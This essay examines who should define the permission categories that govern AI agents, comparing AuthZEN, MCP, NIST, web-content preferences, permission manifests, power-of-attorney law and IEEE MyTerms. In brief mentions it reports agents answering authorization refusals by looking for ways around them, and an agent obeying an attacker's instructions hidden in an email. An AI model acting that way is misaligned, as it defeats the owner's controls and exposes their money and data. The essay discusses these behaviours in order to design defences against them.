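The OpenID Foundation is best known for OpenID Connect, a standard for signing in to one service with an account from another. Its AuthZEN group standardizes the request that one piece of software sends to another before allowing an action. The software that sends the request, such as a mail gateway, is called an enforcement point. The software that responds, called a decision point, holds the organization's rules.

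A request about the firm's invoices could look like this:

```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "invoice-assistant" },
  "action":   { "name": "send" },
  "resource": { "type": "financial_record", "id": "last-quarter-invoices" },
  "context":  { "recipient_role": "contracted_professional",
                "purpose": "bookkeeping" }
}
```

If the rules allow the action, the decision point answers `{"decision": true}`. The standard fixes only part of this exchange:

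| Part | What AuthZEN fixes | What each deployment chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | it has a type and an identifier | the word "agent", and whether the subject is the agent or its owner |
| Action | it has a name | the word "send" and what it covers |
| Resource | it has a type and an identifier | the type "financial_record" and which files belong in it |
| Context | it is optional and can hold further facts | both field names and both values |
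| Decision | it is true or false | the rules that produce it |

In this example, the recipient's role and the purpose, which matter most to the owner, are both in the part that AuthZEN defines least. If the firm's rules check `recipient_role` but a new mail tool sends the same fact as `recipientType`, the request will still be valid, but the field the rules check will be missing. Rules that allow a message only when the recipient has an approved role will then block the invoices, while rules that allow everything except messages to certain roles may let payroll records go to a stranger.

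The common format still lets a company replace its decision point without rewriting every application that sends requests to it, as long as the new product supports the same names. It also lets one set of rules cover many applications, so an administrator can write a single rule that forbids all of them from sending payroll records. But someone has to make sure the applications all use "payroll" in the same way.

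In June 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced that the AuthZEN group had approved two working drafts relevant to agents. One, COAZ, standardizes how to translate other formats into AuthZEN's four-part request, starting with MCP tools. For example, a mail tool could come with instructions to use its "to" input as the recipient. This would help with mismatched field names, but a firm would still need a directory of people's roles.

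The other draft, AARP, covers what happens when an action can't go ahead yet but might after someone approves it. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of an agent that pays a company's suppliers:

1. The agent tries to make a transfer above a limit the company has set.
2. The decision point refuses but indicates that approval is possible and what it requires.
3. The agent saves a reference to the pending request and can resume later.
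4. A manager approves the transfer through the company's usual process.
5. The decision point checks the rules again, and the payment goes ahead only if they now allow it.

This is a standard way to "ask", the outcome in the first invoice example, where the owner hadn't stated a purpose. The second check matters because the situation may have changed while the agent was waiting. If the accountant's contract ended that morning, an approval from the day before shouldn't be enough to send the invoices.

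The company still chooses the spending limit and who can approve exceptions. Nick Davis of Okta, an identity company that supports the work, says agents now respond to a refusal by looking for ways around it. AARP gives agents a legitimate way to continue but can't force them to use it, so the other routes also need controls.

### The Agentic AI Foundation and MCP

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP, the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. The new foundation's eight top-tier members at launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

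Companies pay dues to join the foundation. Its governing board handles the budget and admits new projects, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions. A company therefore can't buy a vote on whether MCP should have a label for financial data, but it can pay engineers to work on MCP, and some of them may become maintainers.

MCP's maintainers have more control over the agenda than the chairs of the OAuth group do. At the June OAuth meeting, Paul Carleton explained that MCP publishes a list of priorities and that proposals outside it don't receive attention. Proposals also need a sponsor. The list and the sponsor requirement save the maintainers from reading 32 competing drafts, but an outsider with an unpopular idea has to persuade an insider before it gets a full review.

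The maintainers' choices matter because MCP has gone further than the other three bodies in defining categories. AuthZEN can transmit the word "destructive" if a company chooses to use it, but MCP defines what makes a tool destructive and specifies what to assume when a label is missing. The proposals for more tool labels would extend this to sensitive data, giving the maintainers a say in what counts as financial or health information.

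### NIST's agent identity project

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes technical guidance, much of which private companies follow voluntarily. In February 2026 its cybersecurity center asked for comments on a possible project about agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes to show how companies can apply existing standards, including OAuth and MCP. NIST intends to produce a practice guide based on working examples it would build with commercially available products.

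The paper raises three questions: how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, how an agent might convey its intent, and how to determine the sensitivity of data an agent has combined from several sources. All three depend on having suitable categories, but the paper doesn't address who should write them.

The project initially covers agents that companies use internally for office work, security and software development. Booth and colleagues leave for later agents from untrusted outside sources and agents that serve individuals or the public. This limit makes the project easier to manage, because a company can choose one vocabulary and require its own systems to use it. But an individual who sends an agent to a bank, a clinic and a shop doesn't control the vocabulary that any of them uses.

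NIST received more than 600 formal responses from across industry, according to the description of Galluzzo's November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis, according to the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in most places where the February paper used "AI".

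In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* discussed five problems drawn from the comments and from conversations with companies and others:

- People give agents their own passwords, so a service can't tell who acted.
- Agents carry keys that last a long time and work for anyone who steals them.
- Agents have much broader access than they need.
- Agents run on people's computers with all the access those people have.
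- Systems ask for human approval so often that people stop reading the requests.

To address broad access, NIST points to structured OAuth requests and AuthZEN. Both can carry very specific permissions, but neither supplies a common set of values. NIST advises limiting agents' permissions to fit a company's business needs and risk tolerance, which leaves the choice of categories to the company.

The warning about approvals also applies to AARP. A standard way to ask for approval makes it easier for developers to add requests, and an owner who gets 50 requests a day may approve the one that sends the payroll. Broad categories make this worse, because a rule such as "ask before sending financial records" interrupts the owner for every routine invoice.

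In its August post, NIST promised a follow-up on the principles behind durable systems for agents. That follow-up, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), appeared on October 27.

### FIPA's vocabulary field

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an earlier standards body set up in 1996, brought together companies and universities to write a common language for software agents built by different organizations. Its standard defined 22 types of message, such as "request", "inform" and "refuse". Each message could include an `ontology` field naming the vocabulary that defined the terms in its content.

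Suppose one firm's agent asks another's for "open invoices" and names its own accounting vocabulary in that field. The request works if both agents know that vocabulary. If the second agent uses a different one, the field reveals the mismatch but doesn't resolve it. "Open" might mean unpaid in one vocabulary and not yet sent in the other. The second agent could reply with a standard "not understood" message, which is better than guessing, but the first agent still wouldn't get the invoices.

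FIPA published an experimental specification for an agent that other agents could ask to translate between vocabularies. The specification described the requests this agent could receive, but it didn't provide a general method for working out that one company's "client" is another's "account holder". People still had to write those translations and update them when either vocabulary changed.

AuthZEN's basic request doesn't require a field that identifies the vocabulary. Adding one would help a decision point detect when a mail tool and the firm's rules use different meanings of "financial record". Language models have made it much easier to translate between vocabularies than it was in FIPA's time, since a model can read two descriptions and suggest which terms match. But a wrong match in an authorization system can release private data, so someone would need to check the important matches.

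### Names for the uses of web content

The IETF has also tried to define a short list of purposes. In early 2025 it set up the AI Preferences (AIPREF) group so that website owners could state in a standard form how AI companies may use their content. A website could put the statement in its robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors, or send it with each page. For example, `train-ai=n, search=y` would refuse AI training and allow search.

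The group had only a few uses to name, but it changed its list several times in 2025:

| Proposed category | What it would cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Automated processing | almost any analysis of content by software | could block harmless uses, such as research or tools for disabled readers |
| AI training | using content to train a model | which kinds of model and training to include |
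| Generative AI training | training models that produce text, images or other content | the same model can have both generative and other uses |
| Search | helping people find the original page | whether an AI-written summary counts as search |
| Use in AI answers | giving a page to a trained model so that it can answer a question | hard to separate from search and from ordinary software |

The early drafts nested some of these categories, with generative training inside AI training and AI training inside automated processing. If a website's owner refused one category, the refusal would also cover the categories inside it unless the owner specified otherwise. Later drafts that year cut the list to two main categories: search and the training of large general-purpose models.

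The shorter list was easier to understand, but it did not let publishers allow a search engine to show links while refusing to let it answer questions itself. Many publishers wanted that option because a link may send readers to their sites, whereas an answer may not. Companies that run search engines and AI services had reasons to resist a strict boundary, because their products increasingly combine links and answers. Libraries and researchers worried that broad refusals could restrict uses that copyright law allows.

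The group missed its target of finishing by August 2025, and participants were still arguing about AI-written answers at the end of the year. As with Do Not Track, the format for attaching a preference to a page caused less trouble than the names did, and an AI company could ignore the preference unless a law or contract made it binding.

AI agents make the boundaries between purposes harder to draw. When the firm's agent opens a tax website to answer a question for the owner, it isn't training a model, and it may never show the owner a link. The website's publisher may consider this a use in AI answers, while the owner considers it ordinary browsing with some help. Publishers writing a list of purposes would probably classify the visit differently than people who use agents would.

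### Who takes part

Many of the people writing these standards work for companies that would sell products based on them. The draft that WIMSE adopted has six authors, who work for Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. The three AuthZEN co-chairs quoted in the June announcement work for Axiomatics, Cerbos and IndyKite, which all sell authorization software. In comments to NIST, another group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described its members as staff of technology companies, financial institutions and security vendors, along with independent researchers, but didn't mention consumer groups.

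A more systematic count covers JTC 21, the joint committee writing European standards to support the EU's AI Act. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 78 of the committee's 143 members, or 55%, worked for companies or consultancies. Civil society groups accounted for about 9%. The count is only indirect evidence about agent authorization, because the committee works on topics such as risk management and human oversight, not lists of permissions for agents.

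These figures show who attends, which isn't enough to establish standards capture. National standards bodies cast the formal votes on JTC 21's European standards, so a company that sends four people to meetings doesn't get four votes. Those people can still write much of the text, and companies also take part in the national bodies, so counting votes alone could understate companies' influence.

An employer's name is weak evidence of what someone will argue for. Ping Identity and Okta compete with each other, and a standard that lets customers switch suppliers could cost either company business. Engineers at these companies also know where existing systems fail, which an outside group might not. If they did not take part, the standard might be fairer but never implemented.

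A better test would be to look for decisions that benefited the participants and harmed people who were absent. For example, a consumer group might propose a required purpose field, and vendors might block it because it would make their customers' data use easier to audit. Neither the OAuth minutes nor the AuthZEN announcement describes such a case. Leaving categories to each deployment does suit vendors, who can sell the same product to a bank and a hospital, but there is also a good technical reason for it, since the two need different categories.

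The more immediate problem is the amount of work. Fletcher told the June meeting that following agent authorization properly means taking part in about six working groups, and worried that "the same three people" would end up doing all the work. A large company can send someone to each group, but a patients' organization with one technical volunteer would have to choose, and the decision about medical data might be made in a group it wasn't following.

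## The arguments over who should decide

A patients' group with one volunteer has little influence when standards bodies choose the categories, but it might have no more if someone else chose them. Services, legislatures and the people who delegate to agents also have claims to that role.

### The service, because it runs the system

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that websites should decide. A site's owner knows which buttons can cause trouble and is harmed when agents press them too often. The paper cites press coverage of an OpenAI bot that overwhelmed a seven-person company's website. Site owners have no standard way to state what agents may do, so many block all automated visitors, including tools that help disabled people use the web.

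The proposed remedy is a file called `agent-permissions.json`, which a site publishes at a fixed address, much like robots.txt. A travel site could use it like this:

| Part of the file | Example | How a cooperative agent follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource rule with a rate limit | click "Check seats" at most 10 times an hour | its browser software counts the clicks and blocks the rest |
| Resource rule with human approval | click "Pay" only after a person confirms | its browser software pauses and asks |
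| Action guideline | add "_bot" to the username of any new account | its language model reads the instruction |
| API reference | use the site's MCP server for bookings | it uses the server instead of the page where possible |

Each resource rule combines a verb, such as `click_element` or `submit_form`, with a selector that picks out part of the page. The verbs are the same on every site, but they describe actions in the interface, not their consequences. Signing up for a newsletter and applying for a loan are both `submit_form`, so an owner can't use the shared verbs to forbid an agent from borrowing money.

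The file can't force an agent to comply. Marro and colleagues note that the main search engines follow robots.txt, while companies that scrape data often ignore it. They expect agent developers to cooperate because sites should block compliant agents less often. They accept that the idea suits shops and booking services better than sites that depend on advertising, which can lose money even when agents behave well.

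The main problem with leaving the decision to services is that their interests can conflict with their customers'. A subscription company could let agents sign up but forbid them to click "Cancel". Supporters can reply that the company could already block every agent, so a manifest that permits some actions leaves customers no worse off. But blocking every agent also costs the company sales, and a manifest makes it easier to let agents buy things while stopping them from canceling or comparing prices.

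The site's permission is also not enough on its own. A site can agree to accept payments from agents, but the owner of the small firm must still authorize this payment.

### Open standards bodies, because agents cross many services

An agent that books a trip, files the expenses and pays the accountant may have to deal with three lists of action categories, one from each service. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks work on AI security by importance, with help from more than 20 leaders and experts. It places permission frameworks for agents third, behind a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of information about incidents.

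Gekker and colleagues call for open standards and a single core infrastructure that can serve both trusted internal agents and public ones. They mostly want to standardize mechanisms such as credentials and audit records, rather than the names of actions. One author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand that company's market, and independent reviewers checked it with this in mind.

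Bucci and Lu argue that organizations need to agree on what permissions mean and how to settle disagreements, as well as on the message format. Otherwise, two organizations can exchange a valid permission and interpret it differently, and they may not notice until someone disputes an action.

Critics can point out that many participants come from vendors, and that nobody elected them to decide what a patient or borrower can permit. Supporters can reply that adoption is voluntary and that rules like the US criteria for open banking standards can require balance among participants and a way to appeal. But voluntary adoption protects services more than their customers. A mail provider can reject a bad standard, but its customers get whatever it adopts. A government can also take the choice away from services by making the list compulsory, as happened with CPT.

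### Legislatures, because categories allocate rights

A rule forbidding agents from giving away property without express permission would protect the owner, but it would also affect relatives who might receive gifts and the bank that handles the payment. The argument for legislation is that elected representatives should settle such conflicts. American states already do this for human agents through laws on powers of attorney, documents in which one person (the principal) authorizes another (the agent) to manage their property.

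The Uniform Law Commission, also known as the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, drafts model laws that each state can enact, change or ignore. Its members are lawyers appointed by state governments. The commission generally considers an act over two years, and then each state has one vote (Uniform Law Commission, 2025).

The comments in NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006)* explain why the states needed a new model. Nearly all of them had once followed an earlier act, but it left several questions open, so most states added their own provisions. Their rules on matters such as gifts and agents' conduct then diverged. The commissioners drew on a survey with 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions, mostly from lawyers' groups. More than 70% of respondents agreed that an agent should need express authority to make gifts.

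The Act separates ordinary subjects from riskier powers:

| The principal can grant these generally | The principal must grant each of these expressly |
|---|---|
| real estate; personal belongings; stocks and bonds; commodities and options; banking; running a business; insurance; estates and trusts; legal claims; family maintenance; government benefits; retirement plans; taxes | making gifts; creating, changing or ending a living trust; changing survivorship rights; changing beneficiaries; passing authority to someone else; waiving certain survivor benefits; using powers the principal holds on another person's behalf; in some states, refusing an interest in property |

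The standard form is short because the definitions are in the law. To put an agent in charge of taxes, the principal initials the line marked "Taxes". This incorporates the Act's whole section on taxes into the form. It also gives the agent supporting powers, such as hiring an accountant, and a general authority to do "any lawful act with respect to the subject". The principal can narrow any of these powers in a space for special instructions.

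A principal can also initial "All Preceding Subjects" to grant all 13 ordinary subjects at once, but this doesn't include the riskier powers. To allow gifts, the principal must initial a separate line below a warning, and the default rules still cap how much each recipient can get. Unless the principal says otherwise, an agent who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant can't use the power for their own benefit.

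NCCUSL also addressed banks that refuse to honor these documents. A bank generally has seven business days to accept a properly acknowledged form or ask for more evidence. If it refuses without a valid reason, a court can order it to accept the form and pay the other side's legal costs. It can still refuse if it believes in good faith that the agent is abusing the principal and someone has reported the abuse to the authorities. States can choose to apply the duty to accept only to the standard form, which would give people a reason to use the standard categories.

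A similar law for AI agents could let the owner approve "taxes" once and have the word mean the same thing in every company's software. But the comparison fails in several ways. The Act requires an agent to be an individual, a company or another legal entity, so software does not qualify, although the company that runs it might.

Human agents also owe duties that make broad categories safer. They must act in good faith, stay within their authority and follow the principal's reasonable expectations where they know them. The principal can't waive these duties. A person who handles someone's taxes can question a strange request and may have to pay damages for carrying it out. An AI agent with the same broad authority could follow an attacker's instructions hidden in an email, and no one can sue the software itself.

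Many legal categories are also hard for software to check. A $500 transfer to the owner's niece could be a gift, wages or the repayment of a loan, and the payment request would look the same in each case. The principal, the agent and close relatives can ask a court to review what an agent did, but a court can't review hundreds of small actions an hour.

Legislation is slow, too. A lawyer for the Uniform Law Commission said in Financial Advisor's *A New Uniform Act Guides Clients Dealing With Aging Parents* that "uniform laws move slowly". Only 25 states had then enacted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, roughly a decade after its approval. Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) came 17 years after the model act and added an exception for authority granted by a court. Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) lists this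 year's acts on trusts and estates, Native American child welfare, military families' occupational licenses and property transfers to minors.

Supporters of legislation can answer that a law doesn't have to keep up with every product if it lists the consequences of actions instead of product features. Providers often change their features, but giving away money means much the same as it did in 2006. A legislature could decide which few actions always need express approval and let others classify the rest, such as creating a calendar event.

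### The delegator, because the permission is theirs to give

The engineering association IEEE has published a standard, 7012-2025, that lets individuals offer privacy terms to companies. Its backers call it MyTerms. IEEE (2026) traces the problem to standard-form contracts, which let a company set one set of terms for countless customers who can only accept them. The standard aims to give individuals the same advantage:

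1. A neutral nonprofit publishes a short list of agreements, each with a plain-language explanation, a legal text and a machine-readable version.
2. A person chooses one as a default, and can choose others for particular situations.
3. Software acting for that person offers the agreement to a company's software.
4. The company accepts or declines. It can't make a counteroffer.
5. If it accepts, both sides sign and keep identical copies. If it declines, the person's software records the refusal.

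Step 4 is the obvious weakness. If only one airline flies where the owner needs to go, the owner will probably accept its terms. To improve people's position, IEEE relies on many of them offering the same few agreements and on records they could show to regulators or lawyers. A list of refusals might embarrass a company, but it wouldn't oblige it to sign.

In California, businesses must honor the Global Privacy Control signal, though IEEE dismisses it as a request that websites can "obey or ignore at their discretion". A MyTerms offer, by contrast, doesn't bind a company until the company accepts it. After that, it could protect people in places without a strong privacy law, as long as courts there enforce the contract.

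Supporters may also overstate how often companies ignore people's existing choices. IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* says companies "routinely" disregard cookie selections. Matte, Bielova and Santos found that few sites recorded consent after a user refused it, but they didn't check whether advertising companies obeyed the refusals.

MyTerms covers what a company does with a person's data, so it wouldn't specify whether the company's agent may book a flight. Users would need a separate vocabulary for stating an interaction's purpose, and both sides would have to understand it. Buying and selling are two sides of the same transaction, so the vocabulary could have one category for trade and record each party's role separately. The role matters because an owner may want calls from a lender about an existing loan but not from one selling a new loan.

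Such a vocabulary could stay short by using existing product catalogs for details. Its maintainers could add new purposes under existing ones, so a rule against trade would cover a type of sale that didn't exist when the owner wrote the rule. But whoever decided where each new purpose belonged would have the same power as the software provider that files payroll under "financial records".

MyTerms therefore gives users less direct control than it appears to, because they choose from a list of agreements that they don't necessarily write. Customer Commons, a nonprofit that worked to create the standard, owns the "MyTerms" trademark and already hosts one privacy agreement. The standard requires whoever keeps the list to be neutral and not to depend financially on people using the terms. IAB Europe couldn't claim to meet those conditions for advertising purposes. But a neutral organization could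 still choose agreements that most users dislike.

This route hasn't been quick either. IEEE approved the project in December 2017 and published the standard in January 2026 (IEEE, 2026). In May 2026 the organizers of a CPDP conference workshop, *IEEE 7012/ MyTerms in Practice*, were still looking for companies that might use it. *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)* (Curtis, 2026) proposed technical rules for exchanging the agreements, but it was an individual internet draft due to expire on November 21.

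### Where the answers part

Supporters of the four answers disagree partly about whether one list can fit many sectors. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act covers 13 subjects with one form, but it leaves health care decisions to other laws. This suggests that sectors could share some categories and define others separately. Spending money or disclosing information has similar consequences in a bank and a hospital, so both can use the same categories for those actions. The meaning of "treatment" depends on medical practice and health law, and a general committee would probably define it badly.

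People also disagree about which is the greater danger, fragmentation (services using different lists) or capture (companies controlling a common list). Those who would let each service decide accept some fragmentation, while user groups worry more about capture. Fragmentation wastes time and causes misunderstandings, but software can translate between lists if someone checks the important matches. Capture is harder to undo, especially once a law requires everyone to use the captured list. A voluntary list that competes with others can therefore have looser governance than a compulsory one.

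The third disagreement is about whether the same party should write the categories, apply them and settle disputes. The three designs with published texts divide the work differently:

| Design | Who writes the categories | Who applies them | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission manifest | its designers supply the verbs, and each site writes its rules | the agent's software and any blocking tools the site uses | no separate party |
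| Uniform Power of Attorney Act | state legislatures | the agent and whoever receives the form | courts |
| IEEE 7012 | authors of the listed agreements | both sides' software | auditors can examine the records, and courts can enforce the contract |

Separating the jobs helps when a mistake is serious, because a service that wrongly blocks a customer shouldn't be the only judge of its own rule. But separation takes time, and few people would want an appeal over a misfiled calendar event. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. Having one model classify an action and another review the result may therefore separate the jobs without making the review very independent.

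### A small core with sector extensions

In a mixed design, all sectors would share a short list of consequence categories, and each would define its own actions. The shared categories might include spending money, giving something away, disclosing information to outsiders, destroying data, making a binding agreement and passing authority to another agent. Accountants could define "share invoice" and hospitals could define "request records for treatment". Each sector would have to specify which shared categories each of its actions falls under.

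Suppose the owner sets a core rule to ask before any disclosure outside the firm, plus an accounting rule that lets invoices go to the contracted accountant. The system needs a way to decide which rule takes precedence. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, the broadest of any overlapping grants controls, but in software this would let a loose core permission override a careful sector limit. If prohibitions always take precedence, as in Byun and colleagues' database design, the owner can't make exceptions to a core ban. A reasonable compromise would let a specific permission override "ask" but not "never". The agent could then send the invoices without asking, but would still have to ask before sending payroll.

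The people who control the core would have a lot of power even if they didn't write every sector's categories. They would also need to check how sector actions connect to the core. If an accounting software company failed to list "share payroll" as a disclosure, the owner's rule about disclosures would never apply to it. Companies would have a reason to leave out connections that trigger extra prompts, so outsiders should be able to challenge how a company classifies its actions.

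Each of the four parties could have a limited role in the core. A legislature could decide which consequences require express permission, and a standards body could maintain the format and review the connections. Services could propose new actions. User groups could veto the removal of a core category, because removing one would break every rule that relies on it. Since this veto couldn't block new categories, it would be less open to the CFPB's objection that vetoes give one group too much influence.

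The core can also be too small. The earlier power of attorney act left gaps, and states filled them in different ways. The 2006 Act reduced this problem by planning for some differences, such as the two versions of the duty to accept a form. A core for agents could likewise mark where sectors may differ. It would also need version numbers, so an auditor could tell which definition applied when an agent acted.

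New actions will still appear before anyone has connected them to the core. Marro and colleagues let agents ignore optional fields they don't recognize, which works for a new description but not for a new restriction. If a site added a field requiring an age check before payment, an older agent could skip the field and pay. Digital certificates avoid this problem by letting the issuer mark a field as critical, and software must reject a certificate if it doesn't understand a critical field. Marking new restrictions the same way would stop some older agents from working on updated sites, but it would keep them from breaking rules they couldn't understand.

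Bucci and Lu recommend that agents refuse new actions by default, which is safe but blocks useful features. The Act's "any lawful act" clause instead permits them by default, which depends on a human agent's judgment. Gekker and colleagues suggest letting agents take some steps provisionally and undo them if a reviewer objects. That could work for a calendar entry but not for an email to a stranger, and when an action is new, nobody has yet classified it as reversible.

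Asking the owner is therefore the best default for unmapped actions, as long as there aren't many of them. If the mail provider introduces "send later", the owner could approve each use until the maintainers of the mail extension add it. A count of those approvals, without the contents of the messages, would help the maintainers decide which new actions to add first.
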